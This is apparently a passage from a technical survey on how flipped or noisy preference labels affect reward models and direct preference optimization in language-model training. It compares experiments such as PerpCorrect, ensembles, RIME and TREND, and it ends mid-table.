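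Gao and colleagues simulated three kinds of rater. The first reverses each label with a fixed probability. The second chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model at a set temperature. The third adds normally distributed noise to each gold score and picks the higher one, which imitates a reward model that estimates quality imperfectly. They tuned all three raters to the same mismatch rates, in steps of five percentage points up to 50%. They then trained the starting model with DPO, using $\beta = 0.5$, and repeated each run five to ten times with new random seeds. They measured the win rate against the starting model, with the gold model as judge.

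When the mismatch rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the tuned model still beat the starting model on more than half of the prompts, but at 50%, where the labels were random, it lost more often than it won.

Two things probably contribute to this shape. The first is that the information in the labels is proportional to $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ when pairs are close and flips are random. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% removes 44% of the remaining information, while raising it from 40% to 45% removes 75%. The steep part of the curve begins roughly where a dataset of many thousands of pairs carries only as much information as a few hundred clean ones.

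The other is the win rate itself, which has little room to move near its ceiling. Suppose the gold scores of both models are normally distributed with the same spread. A fall in win rate from 95% to 88% then means a loss of 0.66 standard deviations of reward, and a fall from 65% to 45% means a loss of 0.72. The second drop is nearly three times as large in win rate but about the same in reward, so some of the bend in the curve may come from the measure. A win rate against the starting model is also a lenient standard, because even a slight improvement lifts it above 50%.

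The three simulated raters did similar harm at equal mismatch rates, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters more than the type. This is somewhat surprising because Bradley–Terry votes are wrong mainly on close pairs, while random flips also affect lopsided ones, where they distort the learned gaps most. The win rate may not reflect this difference because it depends only on which response scores higher. Gao and colleagues found, however, that filtering out low-confidence pairs helped with the second and third raters but not the first.

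They also tested whether stronger regularization makes DPO less sensitive to noise. Raising $\beta$, which holds the policy closer to the starting model, generally did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate. Raising the dropout rate, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered the win rate significantly. Both changes weaken learning from correct labels as well as from wrong ones.

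Gao and colleagues tested one training method on small, older models. Im and Li's newer DPO experiments with Llama-3.1-8B gave a curve of similar shape on well-separated data, but they measured the share of correctly ordered pairs rather than a win rate.

### Searching against a noisy reward model

Errors in the reward model matter more as the policy moves further from its starting point, because harder optimization looks for the responses with the highest scores. The simplest version is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one. We can measure its strength by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the picked responses and the ordinary ones, which is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 3.2 for $n=64$ and 8.4 for $n=12{,}500$.

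We can convert ranking accuracy into gains from best-of-$n$ sampling if we assume that, among the responses to one prompt, the gold and learned scores are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. The reward model then orders a random pair correctly with probability $c = \tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, and best-of-$n$ sampling yields $\rho$ times the gain that selecting by gold score would give. The following table combines these results with the formula for noisy test labels.

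| True accuracy | Measured accuracy with 25% of test labels flipped | Share of the possible gain from best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 95% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 70% | 60% | 59% |
| 60% | 55% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

A drop in measured accuracy from 60% to 55% looks minor but costs nearly half of the remaining gain.

Wu ran this kind of search with the reward models from his DeBERTa and Gemma experiment. He sampled 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, let each corrupted reward model choose, and scored the chosen responses with the reward model trained without added flips. The gain in that score shrank as the flip rate rose and was effectively zero at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with $n$, because the highest score rises as more responses are sampled, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

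Under the normal assumption, a noisy reward model produces smaller gains but never a loss. In practice, the gold score often rises for a while and then falls as optimization continues, which is called overoptimization. The fall requires errors that are especially large among the highest-scoring responses. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied overoptimization with and without label noise. They used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model with seven billion parameters, trained on human preferences. The gold model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in one version of the data the researchers flipped the labels on 25% of the pairs. They then trained reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters for five passes over the labeled pairs.

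Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of labels because human annotators often disagree at that rate. But two equally good raters who each err 25% of the time would agree on only 62.5% of pairs, near the bottom of the 60–75% range the paper cites. Agreement of 75% corresponds to an error rate of about 15%. The 25% condition is therefore toward the harsh end of what it imitates, and more so because much human disagreement is not error.

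For each condition they trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and combined the five scores $R_1,\dots,R_5$ for a response in three ways. The first takes the mean, the second the minimum, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac15\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalized}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\operatorname{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_5).$$

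In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% on clean labels and by up to about 75% on noisy ones. The gain on noisy labels was larger partly because single models did worse there. The minimum and the penalized score showed no overoptimization in either condition. The mean showed none on clean labels, but with 25% noise its gold score eventually declined. If one member badly overrates a response, the mean can rise enough for that response to be selected, but the minimum stays low if any other member scores it low.

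The spread of scores within the ensemble was much higher from the start with noisy labels. Reinforcement learning with PPO against the mean score then increased it about two and a half times, compared with only about 20% under the penalized score. The five models saw the same flips in a different order, so they probably memorized different traces of them, and their disagreement reveals those traces. But because all five saw the same labels, a compressed reward gap or a learned preference for length would appear in every score, and neither the minimum nor the penalty would catch it.

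In the PPO experiments, a single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2 on divergence from the starting model to avoid overoptimization, which reduced performance considerably. With the ensemble's minimum or penalized score, a divergence penalty of 0.01 was enough. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three. Coste and colleagues collected all labels before optimization began, so they did not test the common practice of gathering new labels on the tuned model's responses.

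More data is the other remedy, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measured its effect. A 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled up to 300,000 pairs to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each dataset size $M$, the researchers recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ sampling reached as $n$ grew to 8,192. This peak followed $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest reward model and noiseless labels. The formula still fitted when labels were sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, which made 33.6% of them differ from the noiseless ones. The $R^2$ was then 0.951 for the smallest model and 0.963 for the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

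The theory behind the formula caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\,\log(1+2pM)\}}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the gold rewards, $K$ the permitted divergence from the starting model, and $p$ the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The cap is the same with and without Bradley–Terry noise. A lower bound has the same form, but its constant depends on the amount of noise, and it takes more comparisons to become useful. The slightly looser fit is consistent with this, although for the smallest model with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted as well as its square root. A high $R^2$ reflects only the shape of the growth, so it would be just as high if noise had lowered every point on the curve by the same amount.

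When gain grows very slowly with data, losing some data reduces it only slightly. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ and flips only multiplied the number of useful comparisons by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, then at 300,000 comparisons, 20% flips would reduce the gain by about 4% and 40% flips by about 14%. The experiment gives only weak support for applying this to random flips, because its 33.6% are honest minority votes, which are concentrated on close pairs and are the kind of disagreement that the logistic loss models. The declines that Coste and colleagues found after reversing labels suggest that flips also create errors that a search can exploit, and counting useful comparisons does not capture this effect.

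### What added flips cannot measure

An experiment that reverses existing human labels starts from an unknown flip rate. If the original rate is $\varepsilon_0$ and a researcher flips a further share $p$ at random, some of the new flips repair old ones, and the total rate is

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0 + p\,(1-2\varepsilon_0), \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad 1-2\varepsilon = (1-2\varepsilon_0)(1-2p).$$

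If a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels were already flipped, flipping 30% at random would bring the total to 40%. A close pair would then need 25 labels to match one clean label, instead of the 6.25 that a 30% flip rate implies. Models that withstand the experiment would therefore tolerate more noise than the reported flip rate indicates.

A developer usually wants to know how much better the model would be with cleaner labels. The experiment doesn't measure this, because it only adds flips to those already in the data. In the same example, removing the original flips would double the factor $1-2\varepsilon$, from 0.5 to 1. A flat accuracy curve between 0 and 20% added flips is little evidence that cleaning would be useless, since accuracy on noisy test labels would barely reflect the improvement.

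Several findings suggest that many labels are already wrong before any are flipped on purpose. When Wu had 50 people judge pairs from HH-RLHF, they agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. If raters were equally careful and each pair had one right answer, that would imply an error rate of about 33%, though disagreement about taste probably accounts for much of it. UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, is also suspect. Cho and colleagues found that an independent reward model contradicted 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs they had not corrupted, which is consistent with any random flip rate from zero to about 23%. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed until a manual inspection months after release. The corrected ratings favored a different response in nearly half of all examples.

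Errors of this kind are hard to catch by asking the raters. In the same experiment, after a participant picked a response, Wu sometimes secretly showed the other one on the next page, labeled as the participant's choice, and asked for reasons. Participants noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps, and many justified the response they had rejected. The swaps were easier to miss because the page did not show both responses side by side, but a review step in a labeling tool could well have the same layout.

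To avoid unknown starting noise, Im and Li did not use HH-RLHF, which they describe as already containing 25–30% noise. They instead used Anthropic's sets of statements about a model's traits, where the better answer is clear. These labels are cleaner, but choosing between two short answers to such a statement is much easier than comparing two long responses.

Relabeling every pair with a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues did, also removes the starting noise, but only because the gold model's preferences are defined as correct. Their gold model was trained on human preference pairs from the same two tasks. If the people who labeled those pairs overrated long or confident summaries, the gold model probably does too. A vote for a concise, better summary then counts as noise, and the tuned policy gets credit for padding. The gold models in the other studies have related problems. Coste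 and colleagues also used one trained on human preferences, and Wu's is his reward model trained without added flips, whose rewards correlate with length.

A gold model also makes the task easier than learning from human raters. Its preferences are a fixed function of the text, which another network of the same kind can learn from enough labels, and its standard doesn't vary as human standards do between raters and prompts. The measured curves show how well training recovers such a function from randomly corrupted labels. They probably give a fair idea of how well training handles accidental misclicks, but a much too favorable one of how well it handles raters who are all fooled by the same answer.

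## Whether direct preference optimization is more fragile than a separate reward model

The experiments with added flips are weak evidence that DPO is more fragile than a separate reward model. Shen and colleagues' reward models kept most of their accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, while the win rate of Gao and colleagues' DPO policies fell steeply once the mismatch rate passed 40%, but the studies used different models, data and measures. The usual explanation for the contrast is that a flip changes a DPO policy directly, whereas in RLHF it first has to change a reward model. A developer can check that model, combine it with others or stop its training early before any policy depends on it.

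### Both methods fit the same scores

With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, label noise affects DPO and a separate reward model equally. A DPO margin is the difference between two responses' values of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and such a policy can give these terms any values that a reward model could give its scores. Both methods then minimize the same loss on the same labels and learn the same gaps. With 20% flips, for example, a true gap of 2 shrinks to a learned gap of 0.99. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model produces the two responses equally often, the best policy under that reward model favors the better response by 2.7 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1. DPO learns the same 2.7 to 1 preference directly.

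Work on robust losses relies on this equivalence. Xu and colleagues write one likelihood that allows for flipped labels and insert either a reward model's margin or DPO's. Nishimori and colleagues show that their guarantee for reward models with the correct ranking also holds for the scores that a DPO policy implies. Any difference in fragility must therefore come from limited data, limited models or imperfect training.

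Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyze the case of limited data. They assume unflipped Bradley–Terry labels, rewards that are linear in $d_R$ features, and a policy with $d_P$ features. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the trained policy falls short of the best possible reward by about

$$\text{RLHF: } \beta D + \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \beta D + \frac{d_P}{\beta n},$$

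where $n$ is the number of pairs and $D$ is the divergence of the best policy from the reference. The first term is the cost of staying near the reference, and the second is sampling error. RLHF can lower $\beta$ almost to zero and remove the first term, but in DPO a lower $\beta$ magnifies the second. With 100 features and 10,000 pairs, RLHF's sampling term is 0.1. DPO's is also 0.1 at $\beta = 0.1$, but 0.33 at $\beta = 0.03$.

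When the pairs are close, label flips multiply the fitted margins by $1-2\varepsilon$ and leave the sampling error in those margins unchanged. This is equivalent to fitting clean labels with the sampling error and $\beta$ both larger by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. DPO's sampling term depends on the squared sampling error divided by $\beta$, so it grows by the same factor, as does every other term in both formulas. The factor is 1.7 at 20% flips and 5 at 40%. Flips therefore worsen both methods in the same proportion, but the method with the larger error on clean labels loses more reward in absolute terms and may look more fragile.

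In one of Nika and colleagues' results, DPO does better than RLHF when the true reward is not linear in the features. RLHF then keeps a constant extra error that more data cannot remove, while DPO can shrink its extra error by lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows. This advantage does not extend to flipped labels, because DPO margins, like a reward model's, are differences between scores and cannot match the inconsistent gaps that flips imply.

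### What a memorized flip does

The calculation above leaves out memorization, which is a real weakness of DPO. Most datasets have one label per pair, and a model with billions of parameters can fit each label separately. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show that the DPO loss then keeps falling as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. On a flipped pair, this pushes the policy toward the worse response without limit. They point out that $\beta$ can slow this process but not change its end point.

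A reward model can also memorize flipped labels, and its loss on those pairs has no finite minimum either. But the resulting error is in the scores of two particular texts. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on fresh responses, which seldom repeat those texts, so the error affects the policy only to the extent that it also changes the scores of similar texts. In DPO, memorizing a flipped label changes the policy directly.

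The DPO loss also depends on the policy only through the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose one policy gives the chosen response a probability of 50% and the rejected one 0.5%, while another gives them 0.1% and 0.001%. Both ratios are 100, so the loss is the same, but the second policy almost always produces something else. Fisch and colleagues prove that some policies with the lowest possible loss put nearly all their probability on responses that never appear in the data. This can happen even with correct labels. In RLHF, the policy receives a score for whatever it produces and a penalty for moving away from the reference, so shifting probability to other responses changes the objective.

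Early stopping is also harder with DPO, because one training run has to both learn the ranking and move the policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1 requires the policy to change the odds between two responses by a factor of about 22,000. Moving the policy further takes more passes over the same labels, including the flipped ones. With a separate reward model, a developer can stop reward training when accuracy on held-out pairs peaks and then train the policy for as long as necessary. Developers can also test DPO margins on held-out pairs, but the two policies in the example above would score equally well.

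### The PerpCorrect comparison

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, ran both kinds of method on the same flipped data. They used Llama2-7B and Golden HH, a curated version of HH-RLHF with 12,066 training pairs and 654 test pairs after filtering, and reversed 10% to 40% of the training labels at random. They call the measure in this table "reward accuracy":

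| Training method | 10% flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.5% | 82.6% | 68.5% | 53.2% |
| DPO with loss correction | 96.7% | 95.2% | 93.9% | 90.5% |
| DPO after PerpCorrect | 97.5% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| Reward model for PPO | 96.6% | 92.7% | 90.2% | 86.3% |
| Reward model with loss correction | 95.9% | 93.7% | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| Reward model after PerpCorrect | 96.4% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

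Kong and colleagues' method, PerpCorrect, repairs labels before training. It uses perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable under a language model. For each pair, it subtracts the log-perplexity of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, and a large positive difference suggests that the label was flipped. Untuned models are little help because the differences for flipped and correct pairs overlap almost completely. Kong and colleagues therefore tune a surrogate model on about 50 clean pairs and fit two mirror-image bell curves to the differences it produces. They add the most extreme pairs at both ends to the surrogate's training data, with the labels at the suspicious end reversed, and repeat. Finally, they reverse every label on the suspicious side of the point where the curves cross. (Their pseudocode has this last comparison backwards, which contradicts their own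 definition.) This doubles the training time, from about 12 hours to 24. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO reached 95% with 50 clean pairs but only 81% with 10.

The paper's definitions make its PPO and DPO figures measures of different things. In the rows without any remedy, the reward model still gets 86% while DPO drops to nearly 50%. The PPO figure is the share of test pairs on which the reward model scores the chosen response higher, so it describes RLHF before any policy training. The DPO figure is the share of test prompts on which the policy's own response beats the dataset's chosen one, and the definition does not specify a judge.

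The DPO figures look more like ranking accuracy than a win rate. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in Golden HH, and it would be surprising if a seven-billion-parameter model beat them 97% of the time. TRL, the training library that Kong and colleagues used, also logs the share of pairs with a positive DPO margin under a very similar name. If the table reports that share, the comparison is fairer than the definitions suggest, and plain DPO ranked pairs much worse than the reward model at high flip rates.

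Even so, the table does not show that the collapse is inherent to DPO. With loss correction, which adjusts the loss for an estimated flip rate, DPO reached 90.5% on the same labels at 40% flips, against 90.6% for the reward model. DPO could therefore still learn the ranking from these labels, and the collapse came from the plain loss under these training settings. Kong and colleagues used one learning rate for all the methods they compared. If that rate was too high for DPO, the plain version may have memorized more of the flipped labels.

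The comparison also covers only one dataset and one model. The tests on OASST1, a harder set of human-ranked conversations, used the smaller Phi-2 and only DPO methods. Plain DPO fell from 67% at 10% flips to 52% at 40%, and loss correction did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate.

### Scoring responses outside the training data

A reward model's advantage over DPO should be largest on text unlike the training pairs, since policy training produces such text. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested this without adding flipped labels. They trained reward models and DPO policies on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes or UltraFeedback, starting from three models with two to seven billion parameters. They used each DPO policy's log-ratios as scores. They tuned hyperparameters separately for the two methods and chose a learning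 rate five times higher for the reward model than for DPO.

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the reward model was more accurate than DPO in 52% of the comparisons between them, essentially a tie. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in more than 90%, and DPO's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 at most. Wrong test labels shrink measured differences in accuracy, so the true gap is probably larger. The tie suggests that the natural errors in these datasets did not hurt DPO's ranking much more than the reward model's.

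Lin and colleagues then let each scorer label new responses for further rounds of DPO, starting from the same two-billion-parameter policy. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval, where a version of GPT-4 is both the opponent and the judge. After two rounds, the win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the reward model's labels and to 11.1% with the DPO policy's own. Both runs used DPO, so the larger gain came from the separate reward model and didn't require reinforcement learning.

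Fisch and colleagues took this further by training a policy to match a reward model's score gaps. Their distillation loss for a pair of responses is

$$\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

This formula does not include the label, so if the reward model has learned a gap of 0.99 for a kind of pair, every such pair gets that target, even when its label is flipped. DPO instead trains on each label separately, and a flipped label pulls against the 0.99 margin with strength 0.73. Both methods approach the same gap on average, but distillation averages out the flips before they reach the policy. Distillation loses this advantage on any pair whose flipped label the reward model has memorized.

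To test the method, Fisch and colleagues relabeled Reddit summaries with a gold reward model. They then selected sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. Every label agreed with the gold model, so the experiment tests skewed data, not flipped labels. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each DPO variant, so this comparison is better tuned than Kong and colleagues'. When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distilled policy earned significantly more gold reward than DPO. Ensembles generally did best in that range, but only when their members came from subsets with different length skews. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run gave no gain.

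Fisch and colleagues also compared the methods on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, without a planted skew and with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. Distillation from a single reward model won 48.2% of the comparisons with DPO and lost 48.2%. They describe relabeling only for the summaries, so the dialogue labels presumably kept their natural errors. If so, using a reward model instead of training directly on those labels made no measurable difference.

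### Errors that a policy can exploit

Reinforcement learning is also prone to overoptimization, which Coste and colleagues found with flipped labels. DPO avoids this weakness because its training never samples from the policy, so it never searches for responses that a reward model overrates. Kong and colleagues' reward models might also have led to overoptimization, but their accuracy figures don't measure it. Ranking is also easy on Golden HH, because one response in each pair comes from a stronger model whose style a network can learn to recognize. That cue is missing when the reward model scores a policy's own responses, which all come from one model.

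None of these comparisons isolates the effect of flips on the final policy. Kong and colleagues controlled the flips but compared a reward model with a policy, at least by their stated definitions. Lin and colleagues tuned each method separately but added no flips, and Fisch and colleagues did not run PPO. A fair test would train both methods on the same pairs with the same flips, from the same starting model, and use a reward model of the same size. Both methods would get equal compute and equal numbers of tuning runs, with $\beta$, learning rate and stopping point chosen separately for each method at every flip rate. The same judge would then compare fresh responses from the final policies with those of a common opponent, over several random seeds and at equal divergence from the starting model.

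A third policy, distilled from the reward model on the original pairs, would help explain the result. If it held up as well as the PPO policy while DPO declined, the benefit would come from the learned score. If it declined along with DPO, the benefit would come from training on fresh responses.

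## What carries over from noisy-label learning in classification

Researchers developed methods for handling wrong labels in classification long before preference tuning existed. Some of these methods carry over to reward models, because a reward model is a kind of classifier that takes two responses and predicts which one the rater chose. Several others rely on features of ordinary classification that comparisons lack.

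### The classification methods

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and suppose annotators swap 20% of the labels at random. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan and colleagues showed how to change the loss so that, averaged over the flips, it equals the loss on the true labels. Write $\ell(1)$ for the loss if the label is "cat" and $\ell(0)$ for the loss if it is "dog". Let $\mu$ be the chance that a cat gets the label "dog", and $\nu$ the chance that a dog gets the label "cat". The corrected loss for a "cat" label is

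$$\tilde\ell(1) = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell(1) - \mu\,\ell(0)}{1-\mu-\nu},$$

and the formula for a "dog" label is its mirror image. If the classifier gives a cat photo an 80% chance of being a cat, the plain losses are 0.22 for the right label and 1.61 for the wrong one. With both flip rates at 20%, the corrected losses are −0.24 and 2.07. Four such photos in five carry the right label, so the average is $0.8\times(-0.24) + 0.2\times 2.07$, or 0.22 again.

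The correction makes training less stable. It widens the difference between the two losses by a factor of $1/(1-\mu-\nu)$, which is 1.7 here and 5 when 40% of labels are flipped. A network that memorizes its labels can also lower the corrected loss without limit.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini et al., 2017) extended the idea to many classes with a transition matrix, which lists the probability that an example of each class receives each label. Its backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of this matrix, which for two classes gives the formula above. Its forward correction multiplies the network's predictions by the matrix. If 20% of labels are flipped in each direction, a prediction of 80% "cat" becomes $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2$, or 68%, which is the probability that the photo is labeled "cat". If the matrix is unknown, the paper estimates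 it from the examples the network is most confident about. When a photo certainly shows a cat but a network trained on the noisy labels assigns a 20% probability to the label "dog", the estimated flip rate for cats is 20%.

Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for losses that work without a known flip rate. A loss is symmetric if its values over all possible labels add up to a constant $C$. With two classes and a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the expected loss is then

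$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell + \varepsilon\,(C-\ell) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell + \varepsilon C,$$

which has the same minimum at every flip rate below one half. One minus the probability of the label, known as the mean absolute error, is symmetric. The logistic loss is not.

Networks usually learn patterns that many examples share before they memorize individual examples, so early in training a wrongly labeled example tends to have a high loss. Small-loss selection therefore trains only on the low-loss examples in each batch. A network that selects its own examples reinforces its own mistakes, so *Co-teaching* (Han et al., 2018) trains two networks side by side, and each selects the low-loss examples for the other.

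### What changes when the example is a pair

The transition matrix is simpler for comparisons. The two classes are "the first response is better" and "the second response is better", and swapping the responses turns one into the other. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) points out that class-dependent noise is therefore equivalent to symmetric noise, so only one flip rate has to be estimated.

This assumes that the order of the responses doesn't matter, but raters see them in some order. Suppose each side is better equally often, and raters err on 5% of pairs when the left response is better and on 25% when the right one is. Then a vote for the left response is correct 79% of the time, and a vote for the right response 94% of the time. A dataset that stores only "chosen" and "rejected" omits the position, so every vote has to be treated as 85% reliable. The swap also doesn't address errors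 that depend on what the responses contain.

Estimating the single flip rate is harder than in classification because few preference pairs have a certain answer. Many photographs clearly show a cat, whereas the two responses in a pair often come from the same model and differ only moderately. If 10% of votes are flipped and the largest reward gap in a dataset is 2, about 19.5% of the votes on the pairs with that gap favor the worse response. Patrini and colleagues' estimator would put the flip rate at 19.5%, nearly double the true figure. Adding pairs with an obvious answer, such as a correct response next to gibberish, can supply the missing examples.

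Small-loss selection can also discard correct labels on close pairs and so exaggerate their reward gaps. On a pair with a gap of 0.85, a perfect model gives an unflipped minority vote a probability of 30%, so its loss is 1.21. Suppose half of the pairs have this gap, the other half have a gap of 4.6, and 10% of labels are flipped. Even with a perfect model, 60% of the labels in the highest-loss fifth are unflipped, and nearly all of these are minority votes on close pairs. Dropping that fifth removes about 80% of the flipped labels, but the votes left on the close pairs imply a gap of 2.6. Training on all the labels would give 0.67, much nearer the true gap of 0.85.

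Liang and colleagues make a related point about DPO. They compare a correctly labeled pair with a flipped one, and ask how close the model must be to its final state before the flipped pair is sure to have the higher loss. The model's probabilities must lie within

$$\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{2}\,(P_1+P_2-1)$$

of the values that unlimited noisy data would teach it, where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the Bradley–Terry chances of a vote for the better response in each pair. At 30% flips, the tolerance is 18 percentage points if raters split 95 to 5, but only 4 points if they split 60 to 40. They propose a loss with a large symmetric part, for which the tolerance is always 50 points.

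The two tolerances are more similar than they look. Both losses fall steadily as the margin grows, so for any one model they rank the pairs in the same order. One loss can therefore separate flipped pairs from clean ones better than the other only by producing a different model. Liang and colleagues found such a difference when they trained Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries with added flips. Flipped labels made up about 34% of the highest-loss fifth after training with DPO and 60% with their loss. Part of each figure is chance, since a random fifth would contain flips at the rate of the whole dataset.

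Training length matters too. Image classifiers often start from random weights and see each example a hundred times or more, which leaves a long early phase for picking out clean labels. Preference tuning starts from a fluent language model and passes over the data once or a few times. During the first pass, the model computes each pair's loss before training on that pair, so it cannot have memorized the label. But every DPO margin starts at zero and every loss at 0.69, so the first batches give no basis for selecting pairs. Co-teaching would also need two large models, and if both started from the same pretrained weights, they would probably make many of the same mistakes.

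When some labels are wrong, extra passes over the training data can make a model worse. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO on data with 20% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the dataset's chosen ones on 56.8% of prompts after one pass, but on only 48.6% after three. With their own method, the win rate rose from 68.8% to 77.8% over the same passes. That method uses their own loss, drops the fifth of the pairs with the highest loss, and adds new pairs in which the model's own responses are the rejected ones.

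An ablation on the UltraFeedback dialogues separates these parts and is the most direct test here of small-loss selection on language-model comparisons. With 40% of the preference labels flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate against OpenAI's older text-davinci-003, again with GPT-4 as the judge, was 82.7% with DPO, 86.3% with the new loss, and 88.1% with the new loss and filtering. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of their method, but in this ablation the new loss added 3.6 points and filtering a further 1.8.

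### Tests in simulated robot control

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, adapted small-loss selection to reward models for simulated robots. Their threshold rests on a short argument. If every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$, the model gives each one a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. The reversed label then has a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, so its loss is at least

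$$-\log(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\log\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

If correct labels have losses of at most $\rho = 0.1$, flipped labels have losses above 2.35, so the two are easy to tell apart. On an exact tie, however, either label has a loss of 0.69. To include ties, $\rho$ must be at least 0.69, and at that value the lower bound for flipped labels is also 0.69, so there is no longer a gap between the two groups.

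Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem because their simulated rater is a mistaken teacher, which casts no honest minority votes. RIME raises the threshold by an allowance that shrinks during training, since the robot's behavior, and with it the data, keeps changing. It also reverses any label to which the model gives a probability below one in a thousand. At 30% flips, Cheng and colleagues compared it with several methods from classification:

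| Method | Walking robot (return) | Four-legged robot (return) | Pressing a button (success) | Hammering (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Dropping the highest-loss pairs | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Selecting examples worked better than changing the loss or smoothing the labels. RIME's advantage over dropping high-loss pairs was tiny on the four-legged robot and the button task. It was larger on the other two tasks, but results varied widely between runs.

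The selection also depended on a good starting point. Before any labels arrive, RIME pretrains the reward model to predict a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. On the walking robot, the selection rules alone scored 457, hardly better than plain training, while pretraining alone scored 483 and the two together scored 741. A pretrained language model may provide a similarly good starting point, which would make small-loss selection more promising for preference data.

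Cheng and colleagues also collected 100 labels from five students who knew only that the robot should do backflips. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted an expert's reward function, yet the robot trained with RIME managed several backflips in a row.

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) extended co-teaching to three reward models in a ring. Each model selects the 60% of a batch with the lowest loss, and the next model trains on those comparisons. On the hammering task with 40% flips, about 80% of the selected labels were correct. For every 100 labels, the method kept about 48 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 flipped ones. On this task, models that trained on their own selections did worse than models that trained on each other's, but better than models trained without selection.

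On the button task at the same flip rate, plain training failed completely, the three models alone succeeded about 40% of the time, and adding one expert demonstration raised that to about 90%. The demonstration did little without the selection. Much of the final result still comes from clean information other than comparisons, since a demonstration shows the robot directly what to do.

Huang and colleagues also tried labels with natural errors, which they got by showing Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash images of the two movements. On a drawer-opening task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong. Plain training with one demonstration succeeded about 40% of the time and TREND about 90%. On the other two tasks the error rate reached 50%, and both methods struggled. The drawer result is encouraging because such errors probably depend on the pair, and RIME often did worse under that kind of noise in Li and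 colleagues' tests.

### Tests on single responses

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* compares 15 classification methods with plain training on language-model feedback. Its examples are single responses with binary labels, so the results apply only indirectly to comparisons. The setting also resembles classical classification in that a small network learns for up to 600 passes over the data from fixed embeddings, which come from a model already trained as a reward model.

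*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 20 rival methods and again with binary labels on single responses. The two teams overlap. The first comparison flips each label with 20% probability, while in the second the probability depends on the response. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation in the unflipped test labels that the predictions explain. Always predicting the average label gives an $R^2$ of zero.

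| Method | HelpSteer, equal flip rates | PKU-SafeRLHF, equal flip rates | HelpSteer, varying flip rates | PKU-SafeRLHF, varying flip rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.09 | 0.64 | −0.19 | 0.65 |
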